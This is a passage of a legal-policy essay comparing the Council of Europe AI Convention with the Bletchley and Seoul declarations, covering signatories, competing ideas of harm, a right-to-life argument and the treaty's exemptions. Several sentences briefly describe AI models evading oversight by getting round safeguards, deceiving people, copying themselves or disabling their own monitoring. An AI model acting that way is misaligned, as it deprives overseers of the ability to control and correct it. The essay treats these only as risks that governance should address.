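| On the Bletchley list, free to sign the Convention but have not | 2 | Australia, Türkiye |
| On the Bletchley list, cannot yet join the Convention | 14 | Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
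| Signed the Convention, not on the Bletchley list | 13 | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Uruguay |

The totals understate the Convention's size. If the EU is counted as its 27 member states in both cases, the Convention's signatories represent 47 states and the Bletchley list 50. But the 13 states that signed only the Convention are mostly small European countries, and none is home to a leading AI developer. The states only on the Bletchley list include China, whose companies make the best open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), as well as India, Brazil and South Korea.

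The United States, where the leading AI companies are based, has signed the Convention, but unless it ratifies the treaty, the US government will have no obligation under it to take any action on those companies. If the Convention entered into force with the EU and a few smaller states as parties, it would affect American companies mainly through their business in Europe, where the AI Act already applies to them.

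Further signatures will not widen the treaty's reach much. Excluding individual EU countries, 31 states and organisations are entitled to sign, and 21 have. The other ten are the four European countries, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

China, India, Brazil and South Korea took no part in drafting the treaty, so they cannot sign it. Once it is in force, the Committee of Ministers may invite such countries to join, but only if every existing Party agrees. A single Party could therefore keep China out, and the preamble refers to extending cooperation to states "that share the same values". A summit host needs no such consent to add a country to a declaration. When New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration, the only visible change was a sentence added below the list of countries.

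## Violated rights and severe risk as two ideas of harm

Governments that signed both the Convention and the Bletchley Declaration accepted two different ideas of harm. Under the Convention, harm is interference with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It wrongs a person or an institution, and a state is accountable for it. In the Bletchley and Seoul texts, harm is a severe outcome that a model's abilities or tendencies make possible, whoever suffers it. A lawyer using the first idea and a model tester using the second would often worry about different systems.

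### Harm in the Convention

Article 4 of the Convention obliges each Party to keep AI activities in line with its existing human rights obligations under international and national law. The article does not list these rights, so a lawyer must look to other treaties and statutes to determine whether an AI system has harmed someone. The Explanatory Report likewise ties the phrase "adverse impacts" to each Party's existing obligations.

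Whether an interference with a right is a violation, and so a harm in this sense, depends partly on its justification. According to the Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, a guide to how the two treaties apply to AI, states may restrict some rights, including privacy, if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), where police had used facial recognition to find and arrest a man who had staged a peaceful solo protest on the Moscow metro. Police who used the same software to look for a kidnapped child might well be acting lawfully.

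Scale matters much less for violated rights than for severe risk. If biased software wrongly refuses housing benefit to one tenant, that tenant has suffered a violation, even if the system treats everyone else fairly. The state may have to answer for it even when a private company ran the software, because human rights law also requires governments to protect people from private parties.

Article 5 extends the idea of harm from people to institutions. States must "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including independent courts, and must seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The words "seek to" make this duty weaker than the one in Article 4, which requires measures that ensure the result. The Explanatory Report acknowledges that "democratic institutions and processes" has no agreed definition. It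 instead lists typical features, such as political pluralism and free and fair elections, which can be harmed even if no individual can show a personal loss.

### Severe risk at Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, traces serious or catastrophic harm to the "most significant capabilities" of the most advanced AI models. The harm may be deliberate, when somebody misuses a model, or unintentional, when a model does not do what people intended. The signatory governments were especially concerned about such harm in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

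Ministers at Seoul described severe risk more exactly. In the text published by the Australian government, they recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised a severe risk in a model with the "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight, meaning that it can evade oversight or tends to. Their examples of evasion were a model getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and copying or adapting itself without human approval.

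The ministers assessed these risks "without appropriate mitigations", so a dangerous capability might no longer pose a severe risk once a developer adds good enough safeguards. A model can also pose a severe risk even if it never hurts anyone.

| | The Convention | Bletchley and Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it harm | Conflict with a right, or damage to democracy or the rule of law | A severe outcome made possible by a model's capabilities or tendencies |
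| Who must suffer it | A person or an institution | Nobody in particular |
| How large it must be | Any size | Serious to catastrophic |
| Who answers for it | The state, including for failing to control companies | Mainly the developer, with governments promising to set up frameworks |
| Usual evidence | The facts of a case and the legal justification | Tests of the model and its safeguards |

The Convention and the summit texts also give governments different roles. The Convention treats the state as both a protector and a possible wrongdoer, and its preamble opposes the use of AI for repression. In the Seoul passage on weapons, the wrongdoers are "non-state actors" and governments appear only as protectors.

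### The argument from the right to life

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) protects the right to life, and so does Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty. Some lawyers argue that this right already obliges states to deal with catastrophic AI risk. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the case for international law in general. Applied to the AI Convention, the argument has three premises:

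1. States must protect people's lives from dangerous activities whose risks they could foresee, including private activities.
2. Developing and releasing frontier AI is such an activity.
3. Article 4 of the Convention carries this duty into the field of AI.

If all three hold, a Party must regulate models that could cause mass death, although the Convention does not mention frontier AI.

Suppose a company in a Council of Europe country is about to release a model that could meaningfully help someone obtain a biological weapon. The government has seen the test results but has no law on the subject. Under the Seoul definition, the model poses a severe risk unless the company has adequate safeguards. It is much less clear whether the model is also a human rights problem before anyone has died.

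#### The duty to protect life

Two lines of judgments from the Strasbourg court support the first premise. *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, then shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The Court held that the authorities must act if they know, or ought to know, that another person's crimes pose a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person. The family lost on this point because the Court was not persuaded that the police should have known of such a risk.

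*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a rubbish tip in Istanbul where methane exploded and the waste buried the homes below, killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas almost two years earlier, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life. According to the *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), the Court registry's summary of the case law, states must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous industrial activities and inform the public about the risks. When a state authorises a dangerous activity, it must reduce the risk to a "reasonable minimum".

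*Öneryıldız* is much more useful than *Osman* for the biological weapon case. The *Osman* duty normally depends on knowing who is in danger, and nobody could name the victims of a future attack. The *Öneryıldız* duty is to have rules that protect anyone who might be hurt. A government that applied it to frontier AI would need some way to license or supervise developers, which goes well beyond anything governments promised at Bletchley.

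The first premise is therefore sound in general, but it is unclear whether it covers a danger when nobody knows its probability or can identify its victims.

#### Uncertain probability

The European Court of Human Rights has come closest to addressing a global, long-term danger in its judgment in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). Four older women and an association complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, and the Court found that the state had a duty to protect people from its serious effects. The Court based that duty on Article 8, the right to private and family life, instead of Article 2, the right to life. Article 2 can apply to climate change only if the threat is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and close to a specific applicant in time and in its physical effects.

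A small chance of an enormous disaster fits this test badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people. That is an average of 10,000 deaths a year, which most governments would treat as an emergency. But the added risk to any one of the world's roughly 8 billion people is about 1 in 800,000 a year, so an applicant would struggle to show a real and imminent threat to her own life.

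Nobody has reliable numbers of this kind. Climate litigants could rely on decades of measurements and an international scientific consensus, whereas the governments at Bletchley admitted that frontier capabilities are hard to predict.

Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to act against a grave danger, is a general principle of international law. Combined with the right to life, they say, it would oblige states to regulate AI's existential risk before anyone can measure it. The weak point is the principle's legal status, which international courts have treated cautiously. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the UN's law of the sea tribunal saw only a trend towards making it part of customary law. A government could accept their argument about the right to life and still deny that the precautionary principle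 is a general principle of international law.

But the Strasbourg court has also used precautionary reasoning. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), people living near illegal waste dumps in southern Italy could not prove exactly what the pollution had done to them. The Court accepted that the risk to their lives was sufficiently serious and imminent because they had long lived in areas the authorities themselves had identified as polluted. It held that uncertainty about the effects on a particular person did not remove the duty to protect. These applicants were living with actual pollution, however, whereas the danger in the biological weapon case would still depend on a future crime.

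Judges assess what the authorities knew at the time, so the Seoul statement may be useful evidence. Nine Council of Europe members signed it, including the United Kingdom, France and Switzerland. These governments would find it hard to argue that AI help with biological weapons was unforeseeable when their own ministers had named it as a possible severe risk. The argument is weaker for models that evade oversight, because the ministers wanted more data on that risk.

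#### No identifiable victim

Only someone who claims to be the victim of a violation can bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights. The Court does not accept an *actio popularis*, a complaint brought on the public's behalf by someone who is not personally affected. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, it rejected the four women's complaints because they had not met the especially high threshold for victim status, but it allowed their association to sue.

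The rule for associations would help AI campaigners if the Court applied it to them, but the Court designed it around the special features of climate change. Sefkow-Werner (2025), in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR’s Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, finds inconsistencies in how the Court decides who may bring a case. This makes a future ruling on AI hard to predict.

Other cases show that the victim need not be identifiable before the event. In *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), which concerned a killing by prisoners who had been let out, the Court accepted that states can owe protection to society in general, although it found no violation. It did find a violation in *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020). Police had let a student keep his gun although his internet posts cast doubt on his fitness to have one, and he then killed ten people at his school. The posts contained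 no specific threats, but the Court reasoned that firearms are so dangerous that the state had to apply its safeguards rigorously.

But in *Kotilainen* the relatives sued after the killings, and a case over a biological attack would probably also come afterwards, because almost nobody could bring one before the model was released. The families of the dead could sue, and they would have a good argument if the government had seen the test results and done nothing. But the Court would rule years later, as it did in *Öneryıldız*, where the final judgment came eleven years after the explosion. Such a remedy is close to useless for a danger that might kill millions, except as a warning to other governments.

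A state can still have a duty when there is no suitable applicant. Parliaments and national regulators have to respect the right to life whether or not anyone can sue, and some national courts have looser rules on who may bring a case. The objection therefore applies more to enforcement in Strasbourg than to governments' obligations.

The duty is also hard to apply across borders, because states owe it to people within their jurisdiction and an engineered disease could spread anywhere. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*, decided on the same day as *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court refused to let young people in Portugal sue other countries over their emissions. By the same reasoning, a victim in Portugal might have no claim against the country where the company released the model.

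#### Whether frontier AI is a dangerous activity

The second premise is more contestable. The European Court of Human Rights' industrial cases involve hazards such as explosive gas and asbestos, which can kill people without anyone meaning to. A frontier model has a great many harmless uses, and in the biological weapon case a criminal would have to misuse it. The Court also accepts that states have a wide choice of means in difficult technical fields and that judges must not impose an impossible burden on states.

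*Kotilainen* is again the best reply, because guns also become dangerous in the hands of particular people. The comparison is imperfect, since guns are made to be lethal and Finland already had a licensing system that the police failed to use properly. But the scope of the duty also depends on how far the authorities can reduce the risk. A developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities, make it refuse certain requests and limit who has access. If such measures work reasonably well, a state would have trouble explaining why it required none of them. The families would also not have to prove that regulation would have prevented the attack, since in earlier cases it was enough that reasonable measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome.

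The Council of Europe's officials and member states have moved some way in this direction. The *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Council of Europe's human rights committee, applies the case law on dangerous activities, including *Öneryıldız*, to AI businesses. It adds that states' freedom of choice could shrink significantly where AI poses serious risks to human rights. But its examples of what states might fail to address are "algorithmic bias" and opaque decisions. The handbook is guidance for officials and does not bind courts, so it supports the second premise but does not settle it.

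Legal scholars disagree about how far judges should go in reinterpreting existing treaties to cover AI. Vasilka Sancin of the University of Ljubljana, introducing a law review's 2024 forum on AI and the right to life, describes the content of that right as well defined and extensively explained. That gives judges a solid basis for interpretation. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer and former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, warns against relying too heavily on courts and expert bodies to reinterpret old treaties. He fears this would overload norms made for other purposes, and doubts those norms can cover features peculiar to AI, such as systems whose workings nobody can inspect.

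Shany's warning seems right for a model that slips out of human control, because no case law deals with anything similar. It is weaker for biological weapons, on which states already have specific duties. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention requires its members to prohibit and prevent the development of such weapons on their territory. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, obliges all states to have effective laws against non-state actors acquiring them. In its General Comment No. 36 (2018) on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee called on states to take all necessary measures to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. The comment is not binding, but a lawyer could cite it without relying on an analogy between an AI model and another hazard, such as a rubbish tip.

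#### What Article 4 adds

The Council of Europe states in the Explanatory Report that no provision of the Convention is "intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations". Opponents of the third premise can quote this against anyone who finds a duty to prevent AI catastrophes in Article 4. They can also cite Stoyanova, who counts the treaty's approach to risk among the parts that became weaker during the negotiations. States that bargained for a weaker text are unlikely to have agreed to a sweeping duty without mentioning it.

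The objection fails because the argument does not need a new obligation. If the right to life already requires states to control foreseeable dangers, Article 4 only has to confirm that this duty applies to AI. The Explanatory Report supports this reading. Under Article 4, Parties are to review their existing human rights frameworks and make sure that these are sufficient as AI develops. The drafters also wanted the Convention to cover future risks as well as current ones.

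But this reply makes Article 4 almost unnecessary. Members of the Council of Europe already owe the duty under the ECHR. According to the Council's handbook, the ECHR applies to AI even in areas the Convention does not cover and in states that never join the Convention. The Convention could help by obliging Parties to look for such risks systematically, though it exempts much research before release. The duty itself would have to come from the case law on the right to life.

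The result would also differ between Parties, because Article 4 refers to "applicable international law". For Norway, that includes the ECHR and the Strasbourg judgments. For the United States, if it ever ratified the Convention, it would mainly mean the UN Covenant. Americans cannot bring individual complaints under the Covenant because the United States has not accepted that procedure. The argument would therefore have the least practical effect in the country with the leading frontier developers.

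In the biological weapon case, rights law gives a fairly strong reason to condemn a government after an attack, but a weaker reason to make it act in time. The Seoul approach focuses on the model before release, but it gives the families of the dead no claim against anyone.

### Whether a severe-risk test can detect violated rights

The severe-risk approach also misses some harms, and discrimination is the clearest example. A recruitment system that marks down women's applications has no dangerous capability. It does an ordinary job badly, and it may be an old or simple system that no frontier test would include. Each rejected applicant suffers a modest loss, and the total might be large without looking like a catastrophe. A tester checking whether the system helps with weapons or tries to evade oversight would correctly report that it does neither.

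The Seoul ministers left some room for a wider assessment. Their criteria for assessing frontier models include foreseeable uses, the context of deployment and "reach", meaning roughly how widely a model is used. An evaluator could use these to examine a general-purpose model adopted by employers or welfare offices around the world, since even a small bias in it would affect many people. But the criteria help only with frontier models, and only if somebody decides that widespread discrimination counts as a severe risk.

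Surveillance raises a different problem, because the system may work exactly as its owner wishes. Whether an accurate facial recognition model is harmless or oppressive depends on who uses it and under what law. Capability tests can measure the model's accuracy but not whether its use is legal. The most worrying user is often a government, and the summit texts barely address wrongdoing by governments. The Bletchley Declaration mentions privacy and data protection but not state surveillance. That omission is unsurprising, since China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that had to agree, though the record of the negotiations is not public.

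The slow erosion of democratic debate is harder to classify. The Bletchley governments noted that frontier models might amplify disinformation. But if thousands of AI tools and accounts reduce public trust over ten years, testing one model at a time may never reveal a severe risk. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), argues that smaller harms of this kind could build up until a society is too fragile to survive a shock. On her view, someone who cares only about catastrophes still has a reason to care about surveillance and manipulation. The Seoul definition starts from what an individual model can do, so it would need considerable changes to reflect this view.

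The Convention does better because Article 5 names public debate and the free formation of opinions. But rights lawyers have trouble with slow erosion too. Someone whose political views shifted slightly after years of manipulated news feeds could hardly prove it, let alone show which system was responsible. Under Article 5 a state must "seek to" protect democratic processes, and it could claim to have done so by running a media literacy campaign. Harm spread thinly over a whole population is hard to address under either approach, as it was for the Court in the climate cases.

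### Where the two ideas overlap

In their declaration, the governments at Bletchley listed human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and other issues and called them all "critically important". One paragraph later, they described a better understanding of frontier risks as "especially urgent", and their agenda for action is about frontier AI. They gave frontier risks priority, but a government could sign the text without considering discrimination a minor matter.

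The Seoul ministers borrowed more from rights law. They encouraged developers to "assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts", wording that would fit in the Convention or in UN guidance on business and human rights. Even in the paragraph on chemical and biological weapons, they listed international human rights law alongside the weapons treaties as rules that states must respect.

The treaty also has elements of risk management. Under Article 1, Parties must adjust their measures to the "severity and probability" of adverse impacts. The Explanatory Report adds duration and reversibility as factors, and an engineered pandemic would be both very severe and very hard to reverse. The preamble also encourages states to consider wider risks, including those to human health. These passages offer some support to a government that wants to use the Convention against catastrophic risk, although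 a preamble creates no duty by itself.

In a speech in Geneva on 7 September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned that the most advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (Katanich, 2026) reports that he wanted independent checks and agreed limits. According to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), he asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines that AI must never cross. His speech has no legal force and does not resolve the objections about probability and victims, but it makes it harder to claim that human rights bodies care only about present-day harms.

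Paragraph 103 of the Explanatory Report comes closest to the Seoul concern about oversight. It suggests that, where appropriate, human oversight should guarantee "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", and that the system should respond to its human operator. This wording could also appear in a safety plan for an advanced AI agent, though the paragraph is about procedural safeguards for people whose rights an AI system affects.

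The wording predates the summits. The European Commission used an almost identical sentence in its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, more than two years before Bletchley, in a passage on human oversight of high-risk systems. Paragraph 103 applies only where an AI system makes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, such as decisions on asylum or welfare claims. It would probably not cover a model that disabled its own monitoring inside a company's computers without making decisions about anyone.

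## Which companies, agencies and stages of development are covered

Under Article 3, whether the Convention applies to an AI system depends on who runs it, for what purpose, and whether it has been released. Paragraph 1 treats public bodies and private companies differently, paragraph 2 lets states exclude national security, paragraph 3 exempts most research on unreleased systems, and paragraph 4 excludes national defence. The Convention covers only AI activities with "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law", so an app that sorts holiday photographs would normally fall outside it. The summit texts have no article on scope, so readers have to infer their coverage from scattered phrases.

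### Public authorities and their contractors

Under Article 3 of the Convention, each Party must apply the whole treaty to what public authorities do with AI. The Explanatory Report defines "public authority" broadly to include ministries, regions, towns, independent public bodies, supranational bodies, and private people who exercise official powers.

The same duty applies to "private actors acting on their behalf". The Convention treats a company that runs a prison under contract and uses AI to assign cells the same way as a state prison. It also covers public procurement, so a town that buys software to rank applicants for social housing cannot leave the Convention's duties to the supplier.

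Stoyanova points out that these rules follow the general law of state responsibility, under which a state answers for bodies to which it has given public powers and for private people acting on its instructions. Borderline cases are uncertain because lawyers disagree on what counts as a public function. In *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* (1993), the headmaster of a private school had beaten a seven-year-old boy with a shoe. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state cannot escape responsibility by delegating its obligations to private bodies, though it did not find the punishment severe enough to violate the boy's rights. By that reasoning, a private school that used AI to discipline pupils might count as acting for the state.

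### Two routes for private companies

The duty is looser for companies acting on their own account. Each Party "shall address risks and impacts" from these companies' AI activities in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. It can either apply the principles, remedies and risk assessments in Chapters II to VI of the Convention to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must explain its approach in an Article 3 declaration when it signs or ratifies the Convention, and may change that declaration at any time.

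According to the Explanatory Report, a state that takes the "other measures" route must adopt or maintain measures against the risks from companies, not just acknowledge those risks. As elsewhere in the treaty, these measures need not be laws, and a voluntary code of conduct might be enough. Some accounts go too far by treating this route as a complete exemption. Hoxtell (2025), for example, writes at one point in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study based on interviews about the negotiations, that the treaty "excludes" private-sector applications.

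Stoyanova finds the two routes hard to tell apart. She has a point, because the chapters themselves let states "adopt or maintain" measures largely of their own choosing. In practice, though, a state that applies the chapters to companies must address each item in them, including a way for people to complain about a company's AI system. A state on the "other measures" route could leave out the complaint process and argue that its measures are appropriate overall.

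### How the clause changed between drafts

The negotiations began with a much simpler rule in the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022), which the committee's chair proposed. States would have applied the treaty to activities involving AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The draft also defined AI "providers" and "users" as any person, company or public authority that develops or uses a system.

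A year later, the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dropped the reference to public or private actors, along with both definitions. The scope article stated only that the treaty applied to AI systems that could interfere with rights. An asterisk showed that the chair and secretariat had drafted the article and the committee had not yet discussed it. The omission did not exclude companies, and it may have been a way to keep both sides negotiating.

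By the draft of December 2023 the disagreement was in the open, with three competing versions of the clause:

- Option A kept the July wording and did not distinguish between public and private actors.
- Option B applied the treaty to public authorities, while for companies each Party would take "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
- Option C applied the treaty to everyone, but its implementing clause asked states only to "address progressively" the risks from private companies.

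The final clause is closest to Option B. It has no reference to progressive action, which might have given states an excuse to wait, but it adds the choice between two routes. The other exceptions changed as well, and not always for the worse:

| Text | Private companies | National security and defence | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Draft, June 2022 | Same terms as public bodies | Defence excluded, no general exception for security | Included |
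| Working draft, July 2023 | Not mentioned separately | Neither excluded in the scope article | Exempt, unless tests or other uses could interfere with rights |
| Draft of December 2023 | Three options | Four options on security, defence excluded | Several options, one of them with research fully included |
| Final text, 2024 | State chooses between two routes | Security exempt, defence excluded | Exempt only before release, unless tests could interfere with rights |

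### Who wanted the weaker clause

States' negotiating positions are not public, so the evidence comes from leaks and interviews. According to Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023), the United States wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies and had support from the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. At a plenary session around the start of June 2023, it proposed an "opt-in", under which the treaty would cover only AI used by or for the state and each Party could declare how much further to go. Hoxtell's interviewees also describe an American campaign for an opt-in, but they name Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom as its supporters.

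The American reasons were largely domestic. Congress had not agreed on how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies. Hoxtell reports that US negotiators therefore felt they could accept binding rules only for government use and for contractors, over whom the government already had legal authority.

Industry groups made another argument. *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), from the American software trade association SIIA, warns that new obligations could derail Biden's progress on AI safeguards, and warns against "ceding regulatory authority" to the Council of Europe. It cites the EU's Digital Markets Act as proof that Europeans single out American firms. But that Act is EU law, and the Council of Europe is a separate organisation that would have gained no power over any company under any of the drafts. According to Hoxtell, the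 companies with seats at the talks said little because they saw early on that the treaty would cause them few problems.

The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover companies by default but was willing to let states opt out. The National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* reports that the proposed opt-out was limited in time and applied only to certain obligations. Hoxtell says that the opt-in prevailed, but the final clause is a hybrid, since every Party has some duty regarding companies and must declare how it will meet that duty. The Commission had argued for the compulsory declaration. But a state that promises "other appropriate measures" avoids having to announce that it has exempted its companies from a human rights treaty, which would be embarrassing.

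#### The critics

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, was part of the EU delegation, but it published some of the sharpest criticism of the draft on the day the last plenary opened. EDPS (2024) called the draft a possible "missed opportunity" and argued that a treaty covering only public authorities would contradict the ministers' mandate for one of a "transversal character", meaning one that cuts across sectors. The final clause partly addresses this objection because it does not exclude companies entirely. It does not address the EDPS's other complaint, that such general provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty in different ways.

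Civil society groups were blunter. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, warned of "a blank check for Big Tech". After the treaty's adoption, ECNL's *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* complained that governments had ignored calls to avoid double standards for the public and private sectors. Their argument is strong because companies build most AI systems and use many of them to decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat, and a rejected applicant suffers the same discrimination from a private landlord as from a public one.

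The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) warmly welcomed the treaty but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent", which is probably the most accurate short description of the treaty's scope. According to its formal opinion, the Assembly had wanted private actors included since at least 2020. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Assembly called on member states to make up for this weakness by applying the treaty fully to companies when they ratify it.

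#### The defence

The main defence of the weaker clause is that it kept non-European states in the negotiations. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes a need to keep Canada, Japan and the United States involved, even though the compromise let states "pick and choose". The Council of the European Union lists the treaty's international reach among the Union's objectives, and Hoxtell reports that Germany, France, Spain and several other EU members preferred wide participation to an ambitious text that few states would join. They gave up little at home by accepting a weak clause, because the EU was about to have its own AI law, but people in countries without such a law had more to lose.

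This defence is right about signatures, since the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and the United Kingdom have all signed, but it is unproven on obligations because none of them has ratified. One of Hoxtell's interviewees thought American ratification very unlikely under President Trump. But a stricter clause would probably not have bound American companies either, since the United States could have declined to join. It would have helped mainly in smaller signatory states that might have accepted it anyway.

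### The three declarations so far

The Dutch Treaty Database contained three Article 3 declarations in late October 2026. They show how different the results can be.

When Norway signed the Convention on 5 September 2024, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, without conditions. If it ratifies, it will have the broadest duty of the three.

Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025. Its declaration repeats the wording of Article 3 without naming any measures. That is probably enough to comply, since a state has to specify only which route it will take, but it does not tell Ukrainians what protection to expect from companies. Negotiators designed the flexible route largely with the United States in mind, but Ukraine, which hopes to join the EU, is so far the only signatory to have declared that it will use it.

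The EU made its declaration when it ratified the convention in May 2026. Like Norway, it will apply the chapters to companies, but through the AI Act. Its wording is also narrower, because it refers to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU and doesn't mention developing them. A company that trains a model in Europe without selling or using it there may therefore be outside the declaration, though rules on selling a system often affect how a company builds it.

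The other 18 signatories have made no declaration and need not make one until they ratify. Until then, nobody can be sure how far the Convention would apply to companies in the United Kingdom, Japan or the United States.

### National security and national defence

Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, but it can choose to. The exception covers private contractors as well as intelligence agencies, because it depends on the activity's purpose rather than who carries it out.

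The Explanatory Report sets three limits in paragraph 32:

- The exception applies "only if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security.
- Dual-use systems stay within the Convention insofar as their intended use is for something else.
- Ordinary police work stays within it too, including work on threats to public security, unless national security is at stake.

Suppose an intelligence service buys face recognition software to track foreign spies and then lends it to the police, who use it against shoplifters. The Convention exempts the tracking of spies but still covers the police's use. The government itself would normally decide whether a use counts as a security matter, though, and the public might never hear of the case. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* objects that almost any activity can be presented as a security matter in tense times. The Convention has no body that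 can overrule such a claim.

Exempt activities must still respect human rights law. In Europe that requirement has force because the European Court of Human Rights already reviews secret surveillance. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), for example, the court found that Britain's bulk interception of communications lacked adequate safeguards. But the court's power to review surveillance doesn't depend on the AI Convention, and no equivalent court covers the United States, Canada or Japan.

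The United States and the EU took opposite sides on this exception from those they had taken on companies. According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted national security included so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The European Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU member states had insisted on keeping security out of the AI Act and took the same position on the treaty. Hoxtell's account rests on interviews, and participants may describe their own motives too favourably. Still, it suggests that the common account, in which the United States weakened the treaty and the EU defended it, is too simple.

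Civil society groups had opposed any such exception. In a joint statement published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a Swiss digital rights group, they asked negotiators to exempt neither defence nor national security. Hoxtell counts the reference to human rights law in the final clause as a victory for these groups, but it was a modest one. Three of the four options from December 2023 allowed states to use the exemption only "if" their activities complied with international law and only for "essential" security interests. The final text drops the word "essential" and replaces the condition with an "understanding" that states will comply.

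Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the Convention. The drafters had little choice, because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 already excludes defence from its work, and they copied the statute's wording. The Explanatory Report adds that other international law still applies to military AI. Paragraph 32 of the report explains dual use in relation to national security, but there is no matching passage on defence. It is therefore unclear whether the Convention would apply to software that an army uses for ordinary office work, such as recruitment.

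### Research and unreleased systems

Under Article 3(3), the Convention does not apply to research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing "or similar activities" could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Hoxtell describes the dispute over research as minor compared with those over companies and security. Civil society groups wanted clear obligations from the design stage onwards. Officials feared that rules on research would hold back innovation and argued that violations mostly occur once people use a system. The research exemption makes the final text weaker than the Zero Draft, which expressly included research, but the text is stricter than the working draft of July 2023, which exempted research even on systems already in use.

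The Explanatory Report narrows the exemption further. Once developers release AI systems, those systems should in principle comply with the Convention, "including in regard to their design and development". A company that trained a recruitment tool on biased data could not defend it by saying that the training took place during the exempt period. Researchers must also follow human rights law and professional ethics throughout.

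Two other provisions apply even to exempt research. Article 13 calls on states to enable controlled environments where developers can test systems under official supervision. Article 25(2) concerns the exchange of information between Parties, including on risks that arise in research. Neither requires a developer to tell the authorities that it is running an experiment.

A system that a company uses only internally is the hardest case. The Explanatory Report lists supply, deployment and operation as separate stages but doesn't define "made available for use". If the phrase means supply to outsiders, a model that thousands of employees rely on every day might still count as unreleased, whereas the exemption ends much earlier if access for employees is enough. The more natural reading is that daily use is no longer research on that model, whatever the company calls it. But using an internal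 model to help build the next one is also research on an unreleased system, and the exemption may well cover it.

### What the summit texts cover

Unlike the Convention, the summit texts assign responsibility directly to AI developers. At Bletchley, governments declared that the developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. The Seoul ministers, in the texts republished by the Australian government, reaffirmed the "particular responsibility" of developers and called for attention to safety "throughout the AI lifecycle". On paper, a company is therefore responsible from the start of design, with no exemption for research and no choice for its government in how to cover it, but no one can enforce this responsibility.

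The ministers use narrower wording when they recognise their own role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. Almost the same phrase, with "and" in place of "or", appears in the leaders' two Seoul texts, in passages on sustainable technology and the work of AI safety institutes. Three uses in two days suggest that negotiators chose the words carefully. They most likely wanted to exclude military and intelligence systems without saying so, although the texts give no reason.

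The phrase applies to only part of the statement. Ministers also promised to promote outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions" that could pose severe risks, and to help identify thresholds for the design and development of such models. Neither promise is limited to models on the market. A government that wanted to examine an unreleased model could cite these promises, although a government reluctant to do so could cite the narrower sentence on frameworks.

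The gaps in the two instruments overlap considerably:

| System | The Convention | The Seoul sentence on frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon or military command system | Excluded | Left out, unless commercially or publicly available |
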